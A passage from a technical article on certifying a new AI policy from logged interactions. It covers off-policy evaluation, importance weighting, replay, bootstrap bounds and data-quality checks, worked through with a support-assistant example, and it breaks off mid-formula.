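# Certifying a new AI policy from logged interactions: can bootstrap bounds on replay estimates support a release decision?

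## What a log can say about a policy that has never run

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one way of making decisions would perform, using records collected while another was in use. Statisticians and engineers apply it to news recommendation, advertising, medical treatment and, more recently, assistants built on language models. An organisation that has run a system for months has a large log of the system's actions and their results, and would like to learn from it whether a new version is good and safe enough to release.

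### Contexts, actions and missing outcomes

A context is what the system knows when it has to decide, such as a customer's message and account type. An action is one of the options open to it, and an outcome is what follows, such as whether the customer's problem is solved. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each context, possibly at random with probabilities that depend on the context. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) use the example of a streaming service's home page, where the context is the user and the time of day, the action is the playlist or podcast shown in the most prominent slot, and the outcome is whether the user plays it.

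A log of such decisions shows what happened after the action the system took, but not what would have happened after the others. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) called this the "partial-label" nature of the data in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. For each visit, their log from the Yahoo! front page recorded the user, the article on display and whether the user clicked. If a new recommender would have displayed a different article, the log doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on it. Testing an image classifier doesn't involve this problem, because the correct label for a photograph is enough to mark any guess right or wrong.

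Comparing the average logged outcome of each action can mislead. If a support system offers refunds mainly to customers who are already furious, refunds will be associated with poor outcomes in the log, even if they are the best way to respond to those customers. An evaluator can correct for this if the system chose its actions partly at random and recorded the probabilities it used.

The logging policy is the one that ran while the log accumulated, and the candidate policy is the one whose release is under discussion. The propensity of a record is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action in that record. Write π₀ for the logging policy, π for the candidate, x for the context and a for the logged action. The importance weight of the record is then

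w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x),

the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity. If the logging policy chose an action one time in ten and the candidate would always choose it, w is 10: the record has to stand in for nine similar interactions in which the logging policy did something else. If the candidate would never choose the action, w is 0 and the record drops out. Where the logging policy never tried what the candidate would do, there is nothing to weight.

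The value V of a policy is the average outcome it would produce over the contexts that arrive. If outcomes are scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the success rate. The harm rate is the same kind of average, with each interaction scored 1 if it produces some defined harm and 0 if it does not. Both numbers depend on the contexts as well as the policy, so a log from last spring is evidence about next month only to the extent that next month's customers resemble last spring's.

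If a harmful interaction counts only as a very bad outcome in an average, gains for most users can outweigh losses for a few. Keeping a second number for harm, with its own limit, is one way to prevent this. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used logs from a language-model health coach to compare rules for when the coach should call a tool (web search, code or email) and how long its replies should be. Always calling a tool scored best on the overall measure, but for users with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves, it scored worse than never calling one, on both objective results and satisfaction. The pilot had seven users spread over four such groups, so the finding rests on a handful of people at most, and "worse" here means lower scores rather than injury.

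### Why teams want an answer before a live test

The direct way to learn how a candidate performs is to run it on a slice of live traffic. Li and colleagues pointed out that a live test takes substantial engineering work and may give users a worse experience. They also noted that its results are hard to replicate, because a site's metrics vary so much over time that tests in different weeks run under different conditions. They analysed an alternative called replay, which keeps only the logged records where the candidate agrees with the logging policy.

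Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) introduced the resampling method BRED in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*. They wrote that almost no e-commerce site would let a new recommender go live just for testing, even on a small part of its audience, for fear of hurting the user experience and losing money. That looks too strong as a general claim, since Yahoo! ran live buckets of about two million views a day in 2009 to check Li and colleagues' method. But Nicol and colleagues drew a useful conclusion from their claim. If a team is evaluating an algorithm to decide whether to risk putting it online, the team needs both an estimate and some measure of how far to trust it.

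Even firms that constantly run live tests can't test every candidate policy. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems, gives this as the reason for choosing among candidates offline, since only a few can be tested live.

A live test can show which version of an agent works better, but it exposes some customers to the worse versions while it runs. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer support agent at the company T-Tech that was meant to close more conversations without a human operator while keeping critical errors below 5% of the conversation segments that experts reviewed. The team first compared several versions of the agent in a nine-day randomised trial on 19,118 customers. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the conversations they checked for the winning version and in 3.1% for one of the losing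 versions. About 3,800 customers dealt with that losing version during the trial.

An offline comparison had favored the version that did worse in the live trial, so it was not a safe substitute for one. A model had judged which of two versions gave answers closer to operators' templates, and one version won 74.2% of the comparisons, excluding ties. Live, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, against 84.4% for the other. The judge had measured similarity to the templates, which was not what the company wanted. Logged outcomes are better in this respect because they record what customers actually did, but their value depends on how the outcome is defined. Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contacts separately because a customer's problem may remain unresolved after a conversation closes.

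### Bounds, coverage and the bootstrap

Any estimate from a finite log would have come out a little differently if other customers had written in. A one-sided 95% lower bound accounts for this by being set far enough below the estimate that the procedure gives a bound at or below the true value in 95% of cases. An upper bound is set above the estimate in the same way. A one-sided bound is enough for a release decision because the only dangerous surprise is a candidate that performs worse than expected. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) argues that accurate high-confidence bounds matter more than unbiased estimates where safety is a key concern.

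A bound's coverage is the share of times it would fall on the correct side of the true value if we repeatedly collected new logs of the same size and recomputed it for each one. A 95% bound is meant to have 95% coverage, but its actual coverage may be higher or lower, and the bound alone doesn't show which. If coverage is higher, the bound is conservative and will hold back some good candidates; if it is lower, the bound is too optimistic. The 95% describes the procedure over many logs, so a single 95% lower bound of, say, 79.5% does not mean that V has a 95% chance of exceeding 79.5%.

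When nobody can collect many logs, the bootstrap can produce such a bound from one log by treating it as a stand-in for the population. From a log of n records, an analyst draws n at random with replacement, so that some records appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recomputes the estimate on this artificial log and repeats the process a couple of thousand times. The spread of the recomputed estimates approximates the spread across fresh logs. In the simplest version, their 5th percentile serves as the 95% lower bound. The method needs no formula for the estimate's distribution, which explains much of its popularity. But the log must resemble the population in whatever respects affect the estimate, since resampling can only reuse the records already there.

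One can test a bootstrap bound's coverage directly when the true mean is known. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, drew samples from a gamma distribution with a known mean and counted how often a nominal 95% lower bound exceeded that mean. They chose this distribution to imitate the long upper tail of importance-weighted data, and repeated the test 100,000 times with samples of 20 to 2,000 values. A refined form of the bootstrap erred about 5% of the time at every sample size. A bound from a concentration inequality, which relies on far weaker assumptions, never erred, which means it was much lower than necessary. These results are encouraging for the bootstrap, but the test was fairly easy because a gamma distribution's tail decays exponentially, and real importance weights can have much heavier tails.

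### The release rule

Let v* be the success rate a candidate has to beat and h* the harm rate it has to stay under. Compute a 95% lower bound L on the candidate's value and a 95% upper bound U on its harm rate. The rule is to release the candidate if

L > v* and U < h*,

and otherwise to hold it back.

The first half of this is the test that Thomas and colleagues built into their algorithm. The user picks a performance floor and an acceptable probability of error. The algorithm searches for a promising policy on a fifth of the data, tests that single policy on the rest, and returns it only if the lower bound on its performance is above the floor. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply much the same rule to AI agents in business workflows, using fresh test cases instead of another policy's log. They freeze the agent and its arrangements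 for human review, then require the lower bound on reliability to reach the target. They allow for a second condition on severe failures where a plain success rate would count minor and disastrous failures equally. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a similar check using off-policy intervals. If the interval is wide or overlaps the current policy's value, the user should collect more data or keep the current policy.

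A candidate that fails the rule may still be good. Chatrath and colleagues report each failing candidate either as not qualified at the target or as having insufficient evidence. Insufficient evidence will be common when the log is small.

The rule is meant to prevent false releases, in which a candidate is released without meeting the requirements. The risk of a false release depends on the bound's coverage, and for a candidate exactly at the requirement, it equals the rate at which the bound fails. Suppose the requirement is a success rate above 79% and the candidate's true rate is 79%, leaving the harm condition aside. The rule wrongly releases this candidate whenever L is above 79%, which is also when the lower bound fails. This happens in 5% of logs if the bound's true coverage is 95%, but in 30% if it is 70%. Out of twenty such candidates, a team with 70% coverage should expect to release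 six instead of one, even though every report still says "95%". Candidates further below the requirement are released less often, because the bound has to overestimate their success rate by more. The same reasoning applies to the upper bound on harm, which fails when it falls below the true value.

### A support assistant with 10 strategies

The numbers from here on come from one example. A company runs a support assistant that picks one of 10 reply strategies for each incoming message, such as asking a clarifying question or walking the customer through a fix. The company has logged 200,000 interactions in which the assistant picked the strategy uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/10. The live system resolves 79% of cases, and we treat this figure as known.

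The candidate always chooses the same strategy in the same context and does not learn as it runs. Releasing it requires showing, at 95% confidence, that it resolves more than 79% of cases and harms fewer than 1 user in 10,000. Each record has a weight of 10 if the randomly drawn strategy matches the candidate's choice, and 0 otherwise. Replay accepts the matching records, about 20,000, and discards the other 180,000. Of the accepted records, 80% (roughly 16,000) are resolved and none involves harm.

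This log is close to the best a company could have for judging a new policy. The company knows the propensities exactly, and the random draw spread every kind of case about evenly across the strategies. Douglas and colleagues show that uniform logging is the best protection against the worst case when the designer knows neither the future candidate nor which actions work. Uniform logging becomes wasteful as the number of actions grows. In their simulation with 10,000 possible actions, 1,000 records from a log concentrated on promising actions gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from a uniform one. It is also hard on customers, who get strategies at random, and many companies would refuse to do it. A method that cannot support a release decision on this log is unlikely to support one on a less favourable log.

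The harm requirement is much harder to check with those 20,000 records than the resolution requirement. The resolution rate is one percentage point above its threshold and is based on thousands of successes and failures. For harm, the closest comparison is T-Tech's 5% limit on critical errors, where a review of 722 conversation segments was enough to put the rate at 0.7% (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%). The support assistant's harm tolerance is 500 times stricter. A candidate that harmed exactly 1 user in 10,000, and so should not be released, would produce two harmful records on average among the 20,000, and the log contains none.

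## Checking whether the log can support the estimate

The support assistant's log is easy to use because the company chose every strategy at random and recorded its probability. Few logs are collected this way, but an evaluator can find many of their problems before computing any estimate by checking the logged contexts, actions, propensities and customer identifiers. These checks have to come first because a flaw throughout the log will reappear in every bootstrap resample, so the bound will be wrong even though it is narrow.

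### Overlap

In each context, the logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the candidate policy might take: π₀(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0. Counting actions across the whole log isn't enough to check this, because a strategy could appear 20,000 times without ever having been used for a business account.

Douglas and colleagues show that when overlap fails, the weighted estimate leaves out whatever the untried actions would have contributed, so it is too low on average if outcomes are scored 0 or 1. This is conservative for the success rate but dangerous for the harm rate, because untried actions are in effect counted as harmless. A larger log from the same policy doesn't reduce the error.

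The average weight should be close to 1 if overlap holds and the propensities are right, since summing π₀ × (π / π₀) over the actions gives the candidate's total probability. If 6% of the candidate's choices are actions that had no chance of being logged, the average will settle near 0.94. A more direct check is to run the candidate on the logged contexts and look up the propensity of each action it would take. For this, the log must record the probability of every action, not just the chosen one.

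Overlap often fails because a product rule has changed. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in the Microsoft Virtual Agent, a first-line support bot for Microsoft products. The old log can still be used to estimate the likely effect of a rule that removes options, but it has no outcomes for options that a new rule adds. The team therefore logged the list of possible actions as it stood before the rules shortened it. They could then at least find the contexts where new options would appear, and have people label examples to judge the risk.

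### Effective sample size

A log can pass the overlap check and still contain little information about the candidate. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_e = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the outcomes are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)², which is the variance of a plain average of n_e outcomes. The effective share of the log is n_e divided by the number of records, which equals the square of the average weight divided by the average of w². Since the average weight is about 1, this share is about 1 / E[w²].

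Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly among four actions and the candidate picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights are 2.8 for the first action and 0.4 for the others, so

E[w²] = ¼ × (2.8² + 3 × 0.4²) = 2.08,

and the log is worth 1 / 2.08, or 48%, of its nominal size. For the support assistant, E[w²] is 10, so the effective sample size equals the 20,000 records that replay accepts.

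Most companies would rather explore less than that. A common scheme, ε-greedy, takes the system's top-ranked action most of the time and a uniformly random one in a small share of cases. Karampatziakis and colleagues warn against it. With 20 actions and 10% exploration, each action other than the top-ranked one has a propensity of 0.005. If a candidate chooses the top-ranked action in half of contexts and another action in the rest, its matches in the second half each have a weight of 200, and n_e is about 1% of the log's size. Uniform logging over the same 20 actions would give 5%. The team switched to an exploration scheme that favoured plausible alternatives and got much tighter estimates. They also found that training new policies to stay closer to the logging policy could raise n_e fivefold with little effect on average reward.

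How well the log supports the estimate depends on how far the candidate departs from the logging policy. Binshuang Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this on rules that treat the highest-scoring part of a population, such as a retention offer for the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Li built artificial logs using logging policies based on the candidate's own scores, a rival model's scores and unrelated scores. With the least random logging, the median effective share was 56%, 42% and 19% respectively, and the weighted estimate was off by more than 10% in 8%, 13% and 32% of test cases.

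With language models, the overlap between the logged policy and the new one can shrink very quickly. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 3,973 maths prompts at N = 1 and about 25 at N = 256. Weights also multiply over successive decisions. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), this reduced a sample of 500 patients to an effective size of 1.9.

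There is no universal pass mark for n_e, because how large it needs to be depends on the decision. In Li's tests, it distinguished risky logs from safe ones, but within a single log it was nearly useless for telling which candidates' estimates to trust. A low value can still justify holding a candidate back. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) required a minimum n_e / n in addition to significance tests, because in its simulations the tests alone let through too many false discoveries when candidates were far from the logging policy.

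Evaluators should also compute n_e from the raw weights. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, smoothed the weights on 4,961 chatbot prompts, which raised the effective share from below 1% to above 80%. The weighted estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as well as chance. Smoothing evened out the weights, but the log still held few replies like those the candidates would typically write.

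### Choosing a better logging policy

A team that can still influence how data are logged may be able to avoid a small n_e. The team usually knows something about the candidate and the outcomes, so it can improve on uniform logging. Douglas and colleagues show that the variance of the weighted estimate grows with π²μ / π₀, where μ is the action's success rate in that context. The best logging policy for a known candidate therefore takes each action with probability proportional to π√μ.

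In the paper's example, two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time. The better action should make up 96% of the log if the candidate takes it 90% of the time, but only 25% if the candidate takes it 10% of the time. When there are several possible candidates, the designer replaces π, the probability that the candidate takes an action, with its root mean square across them. If μ, the action's success rate, is only a prediction, the designer should first shrink it towards the average for that context, and shrink noisier predictions more.

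When the candidate always takes the same action in a given context, as the support assistant's candidate does, the formula gives the candidate itself as the policy to run, which amounts to a live test. As a compromise, the company could give the candidate's strategy half the traffic in each context and split the rest among the other nine. Every match would then have a weight of 2, and 200,000 records would be worth 100,000 instead of 20,000. But the company would need to have the candidate ready before logging began, and half its customers would get an unproven choice.

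Two of the recommendations need care when the aim is certification. Douglas and colleagues found that logging only the k most promising actions could work very well. In one simulation with 1,000 records, the best k was 181 for a candidate that used 200 actions. Some of the candidate's actions then never enter the log, which biases the estimate, but they accept the bias because the variance falls by more. That trade isn't safe for a release bound, because the bias remains as the log grows and the bound tightens around the wrong value. The formula also needs care, because measuring a harm rate precisely means setting μ to the probability of harm and logging more suspect actions. A log designed around success may contain very few of them.

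### Wrong or missing propensities

The recorded propensity has to be the probability of the action the customer actually received. In the Microsoft system, later components sometimes overrode the policy's choice, which made the right probability for the final action hard to work out. A second fault came from the random seed, which the system set from identifiers so that a customer who repeated a query would get a consistent answer. One supposedly unique identifier began arriving empty for a large fraction of the data, and the offline results stopped matching the live ones. Customers who share a seed also share a random draw, so their actions are no longer independently random, regardless of the propensities recorded in the log.

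Many such faults show up in simple counts. In a uniform log of 200,000 records, each of the 10 strategies should appear 20,000 times, give or take 270. The shares should also be even within each account type and each week.

If nobody recorded the propensities, an evaluator can estimate them from the log, but the results may be much less accurate. In Li's benchmark, replacing exact propensities with estimates raised the share of cases with errors above 10% from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model. Li's artificial logging policies were hard to recover, so estimating propensities for a simpler real policy should add less error.

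Poor propensity estimates can also make n_e misleading. The crudest model in the benchmark gave every customer the same propensity, and under that model the cases with the highest n_e had the largest errors. With a constant propensity, n_e mostly reflects how many records match the candidate. Matches are most common where the logging policy nearly always agreed with the candidate, and the few disagreements in those cases can have tiny true propensities that a constant propensity doesn't reflect.

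For language models, an evaluator can compute the probability a model assigns to an existing reply, but these probabilities may be unreliable too. When Landesberg and Narayan compared a model with its clone, every record should have had a weight of 1, making the effective share 100%, but they got 26%.

### Hidden causes of both action and outcome

Even accurate counts can't show everything that influenced the choice of action. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) states the condition that the logged action may depend only on the recorded context and on randomness unrelated to anything else. If this condition fails, even unlimited data may not determine how well the candidate would perform.

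Suppose staff choose between two strategies, and half of all cases are hard. Both strategies resolve 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, so either would resolve 75% overall. Staff use the first strategy for 80% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones, but don't record the difficulty. In the log, the first strategy resolves 66% of its cases and the second resolves 84%. An evaluator who sees each strategy used half the time will set both propensities to 0.5 and estimate 84% for a candidate that always uses the second. Overlap looks fine, the average weight is 1, and n_e is half the number of logged cases. Ten times as much data would tighten the bound around 84%, even though the candidate would resolve 75%.

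Such an error can produce a statistically significant improvement. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned treatment policies on the medical records of 44,894 stroke patients. In one analysis, the estimated improvement over doctors was 0.0101 on the study's outcome score (p = 0.0002). Sicker patients tended to receive more intensive treatment and recover less well, and the outcome score partly reflected their initial condition. After Rhee removed the part of the outcome that initial condition predicted, the estimated improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee treats this adjustment as a stress test because it doesn't establish the treatments' effects.

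Usage logs from language models have the same problem when users pick the model. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) propose adding two sources of data: a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns each model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how users score a given output when they haven't chosen the model, and the simulator shows which outputs each model would produce. Averaging the experiment's scores over the simulator's outputs gives the model's value. They prove that these two sources are enough, and that the log serves only to reduce estimation error.

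The proof assumes that the simulator reproduces what the model would do in use, that its outputs are of kinds the experiment covered, and that users in the experiment resemble those the company cares about. The result applies only to single-round exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden preferences shape later prompts and so the model's later replies.

A benchmark on news summaries suggests how many randomised ratings a team might need. Jin and Syrgkanis measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings and a log of 2,000 records, the shortfall was 0.0128 for the best method that used the log and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. Both the log and the experiment were simulated from one stored set of summaries, so the exact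 numbers may not carry over. Still, a team with a confounded log would probably gain more from a few hundred randomised interactions than from thousands more records of the same kind.

### Logs from a policy that was learning

Many systems update themselves from the outcomes they observe. Each propensity then depends on earlier outcomes, which makes the usual normal approximation less reliable even if every propensity is correct.

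*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equally good options. The experiment assigns them evenly for the first half, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever has the higher average so far. The plain average for each option is biased downwards. An option with a lucky start gets many more trials, which pull its average back towards the true value, while one with an unlucky start gets few, so its average tends to stay too low.

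Weighting by the propensities removes this bias, but the resulting estimate isn't normally distributed. If the learning algorithm favours the option during the second half, the option's propensity there is 0.9 and the estimate is fairly precise. Otherwise the propensity is 0.1 and the second half contributes nine times as much variance. The estimate's distribution is therefore a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't reproduce this mixture, because it resamples records from the one history that occurred and never reruns the learning that set their propensities.

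In simulations with three options, standard intervals around the plain average contained the true value far less often than they should when the options were equal or nearly equal. Hadad and colleagues restored roughly correct coverage by giving less weight to records with low propensities. One version multiplies each term by the square root of its propensity, which evens out the variance. It requires exact propensities that do not shrink towards zero too fast.

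*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, by Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, gives bounds that hold at every sample size, even while the logging policy is learning. The method requires the logging policy to give a positive probability to every action the candidate might take. This excludes logs from upper-confidence-bound algorithms, a common family of learning rules that choose each action deterministically given the history.

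An evaluator can check a log for this problem by plotting the propensities for similar contexts over time and looking for the cause of any changes. The Microsoft team updated its policy on a regular schedule, such as once a day, and kept it fixed between updates. Labeling each record with the policy's version number would make such changes easy to trace.

### Repeated customers

The formula for n_e assumes independent outcomes, but outcomes for the same customer tend to be similar. Suppose 50,000 customers each write four times, replay accepts 20,000 of the 200,000 records, and the correlation between outcomes for the same customer is 0.2. If the system draws a strategy once per customer and the candidate also keeps to one strategy per customer, replay accepts either all four of a customer's records or none. The variance is then 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as large as for independent records,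 so the 20,000 accepted records are as informative as 12,500 independent ones. If the system instead draws a new strategy for each interaction, replay accepts on average only 0.3 other records from the same customer for each accepted record, which raises the variance by 6%.

The evaluator can handle this kind of dependence by resampling whole customers instead of single records. Dependence is harder to handle when one reply changes what happens next, as when a customer gets a bad answer and writes back angry. The later context then depends on the earlier action, so the candidate would have faced different contexts from those in the log. Even Waudby-Smith and colleagues, who allow contexts to depend on earlier contexts, rule out dependence on earlier actions. An evaluator who finds many quick return visits should treat the whole conversation as the unit.

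### Keeping training and certification apart

Suppose the company had built its candidate from the same log by sorting messages into 1,000 equally common types and choosing the strategy with the highest observed resolution rate for each. Each combination of type and strategy would have about 20 records. If all ten strategies really resolved 79% of messages of every type, the highest of the ten observed rates would still average about 92% by luck alone. Replay would keep exactly the records that produced those highest rates, so it would estimate 92%. An ordinary 95% lower bound would be above 91%, even though the candidate would resolve only 79% of messages after release.

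Li measured the same effect with an estimator that also models the outcomes. Training and evaluating on the same data overstated the policy's value by about 7% on one dataset and 24% on another. Fitting only the outcome model on separate data, a common remedy, increased the error in all eight settings where Li knew the true effects. Relearning the policy on separate parts of the data reduced the error by 58% to 92%, but this evaluates the training procedure rather than one particular policy.

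For a release decision, the simplest solution is to train on one part of the log, freeze the candidate and certify it on the rest. The split should be by customer, so that nobody's records fall on both sides. If the team tests several candidates on the certification part, it also needs to correct the bounds for multiple comparisons.

### The checks for the support assistant

In the example, each of the 200,000 interactions comes from a different customer, and the company trained the candidate on an earlier, separate log.

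| Check | What to look for | Result for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | A positive propensity for every action the candidate may take, in each context | Pass: every strategy had a propensity of 1/10 everywhere |
| Effective sample size | n_e large enough for the decision | 20,000: ample for the resolution rate, doubtful for harm |
| Propensities | Recorded at the time, with action counts that match them | Pass: exact, with about 20,000 records per strategy |
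| Hidden causes | Nothing outside the recorded context influenced the action | Pass: the draw was random |
| Learning during logging | Propensities that don't depend on earlier outcomes | Pass: they never changed |
| Repeated customers | Several records per customer, or replies that affect later contexts | Pass: one record per customer |
| Separate data | No certification records used in training | Pass: all 200,000 records are available |

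## Estimating performance by replay and by weighting

With the checks done, the company can estimate how often the candidate would resolve a case. The simplest method is replay, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) first sketched in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. They used it to compare news recommenders on more than 33 million logged events from the Yahoo! front page, and found that a recommender that took account of the user got 12.5% more clicks than one that didn't. Their 2011 paper added the guarantees.

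### Replay step by step

The evaluator starts with an empty history and goes through the log in order. For each record, the evaluator

1. gives the candidate the logged context and notes which action it would take;
2. accepts the record if the logged action is the same, adding it to the history and its outcome to a running total;
3. otherwise skips the record, as though it had never happened.

The estimate is the total divided by the number of accepted records. For the support assistant, this is about 16,000 resolved cases out of 20,000, or 80%.

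Replay works because the logged actions were random. With K equally likely actions, the logged action matches the candidate's choice with probability 1/K, regardless of the context or the outcome that would follow. The accepted records are therefore a fair sample of the contexts that arrive, each with the outcome of the action the candidate would have taken. A candidate that learns as it runs also gets the accepted history at step 1. It must not get the skipped records, because in live use it would receive outcomes only for the actions it took.

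Li and colleagues prove that any history of T accepted records is exactly as probable under replay as in live use, provided the log is long enough to supply it. With K actions, collecting T accepted records takes K·T logged records on average and, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than 2K(T + ln(1/δ)). For 20,000 accepted records and 10 actions, the average is 200,000 and the formula gives a 99% limit of about 400,000. This is very conservative, since a direct calculation gives a limit of about 203,000.

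A real log has a fixed length L, so the number of accepted records varies. Li and colleagues warn that this may bias the estimate. Their warning applies to candidates that learn, because the performance of such candidates depends on how many records they have learned from. For a fixed policy on a uniform log, the accepted records are a random sample however many there are, so the estimate is unbiased as long as at least one record is accepted.

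For a fixed policy, Li and colleagues also show that the error is of order √(K·V/L) with high probability. For the support assistant, this is 0.6 percentage points. The usual standard error of an average of 20,000 outcomes, √(V(1 − V)/20,000), is smaller, at 0.28 points, because it includes a factor of 1 − V that the theorem leaves out. The two agree for rare outcomes. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, both give an error of about 0.7 in 10,000, nearly as large as the rate.

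No such result holds for learning algorithms in general. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. The first context is a coin flip. The algorithm always takes the good action if the coin lands heads and always takes the bad one if it lands tails. Its expected payoff is 0.5 per step, but every run averages either 1 or 0, so the estimate is off by 0.5 however long the log is. The evaluator can split the log into separate parts, replay the algorithm on each and average the results, but then the precision depends on the number of parts, and each run is shorter.

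Replay estimates vary much less for common learning algorithms. Li and colleagues replayed three of them 100 times each on random halves of a day's log of 4 million visits, and the standard deviation of the estimated click rate was at most 2.4% of its mean. This figure excludes variation between days, because all the halves came from the same day.

### The Yahoo! tests of 2009 and 2010

Li and colleagues also compared replay with live results in conditions that broke some of the theorems' assumptions. The available articles changed over time, the same people returned, and business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, but the log did not show when this happened.

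In the first test, Yahoo! showed randomly chosen articles to a share of its visitors from 1 to 10 November 2009. The resulting log had about 40 million events, with about 20 articles to choose from at any moment, so a candidate policy would match about 2 million events on average. Another group of visitors saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. Li and colleagues replayed the same sequence of choices on the random log. The offline and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles and for the whole policy on each day, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

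Li and colleagues corrected the comparison by counting a user's consecutive views of one article as a single view. They did this because visitors in the live group kept seeing the same winning article, and people are probably less likely to click on an article they have already skipped.

For learning algorithms, the business rules prevented a direct comparison of click rates. Li and colleagues instead divided each algorithm's offline click rate by its live click rate for each day, and checked whether this ratio was similar across algorithms. Over 16 days in 2009, they compared a recommender based on overall popularity with one based on popularity within 18 age and gender groups. The regression slope between their ratios was 1.019. Over 18 days in 2010, they compared the popularity recommender with a fully personalised one, and the slope was 1.113.

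A slope near 1 means that the rules distorted both algorithms' results to a similar degree, not that offline click rates were within 2% of live ones. The daily ratios also scattered around the two regression lines, with standard deviations of 0.056 and 0.075. Replay this accurate is enough to identify the better of two quite different recommenders, which was Yahoo!'s purpose. The support assistant has a much smaller margin, 80% against a required 79%, and an unlogged rule that lowered its live results by 2% would bring it below 79%.

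### Rejection sampling for uneven logs

If the logging policy was random but not uniform, the evaluator can extend replay through rejection sampling. Let w be a record's importance weight and M the largest weight that any context and action could produce. The evaluator accepts each record with probability w/M. An action that the logging policy took with probability π₀ then enters the accepted set with probability π₀ × w/M = π/M, which is proportional to the probability π that the candidate would take it. Since the average weight is 1, the evaluator keeps a share 1/M of the log.

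In the earlier example, the log has four equally likely actions, and the candidate chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. M is 2.8, so with rejection sampling the evaluator keeps every record of the first action and one in seven of the others, or 36% of the log. With replay, the evaluator would draw an action from the candidate for each record and keep only the records that match, or 25% of the log. Rejection sampling keeps more records because it uses the candidate's known probabilities instead of a single draw.

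A single very small propensity makes M large. In the earlier example with 20 actions and 10% exploration, M is 200, so only 0.5% of the log remains.

Giving each context its own M keeps a few contexts that need a large M from lowering the acceptance rate in the rest, but it distorts the estimate when the evaluator makes a single pass through a mixed log. If half the contexts have M = 2 and the other half M = 10, the evaluator would accept five times as many records from the first half, and the mix of customers in the estimate would no longer match the real one. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out a method with separate limits, but it sorts the log into a queue for each state of the system and draws the next record from the queue for the current state.

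### Weighting every record

Weighting keeps the whole log and counts each record in proportion to w. Writing r for the outcome and n for the number of records, the inverse-propensity estimate is

V_IPS = (1/n) × sum of w·r.

The weighted estimate is unbiased if overlap holds and the propensities are correct, and its variance is (E[w²r²] − V²)/n. This variance can be high because the weighted terms can be large. For example, weighting a uniform log over K actions stretches outcomes from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to K (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025).

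On the support assistant's log, the inverse-propensity estimate has a standard error of 0.61 points, more than twice replay's 0.28. Both use the same matching records, but replay divides by the actual number of matches, while the inverse-propensity estimate divides by the expected number, 20,000. If 20,200 records match by chance and 80% of them are resolved, replay gives 80% and the inverse-propensity estimate gives 80.8%, a difference that could account for most of the assistant's margin.

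The self-normalised estimate removes this problem by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V_SN = (sum of w·r) / (sum of w).

*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposed this self-normalised estimator for learning from logged decisions. Its bias is of order 1/n and disappears as the average weight approaches 1, and in large logs its variance is about E[w²(r − V)²]/n. In one test in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), self-normalising raised the squared bias of a weighted estimator from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its mean squared error from 314.8 to 10.6. With better-behaved weights, it only reduced the error from 1.51 to 1.36, and Taufiq found cases where it made the error slightly worse. Self-normalising also barely improves estimates of the harm rate, because V is close to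 zero there and subtracting it hardly changes r.

Another remedy is to subtract a constant β from every outcome before weighting and add it back afterwards:

V_β = β + (1/n) × sum of w·(r − β).

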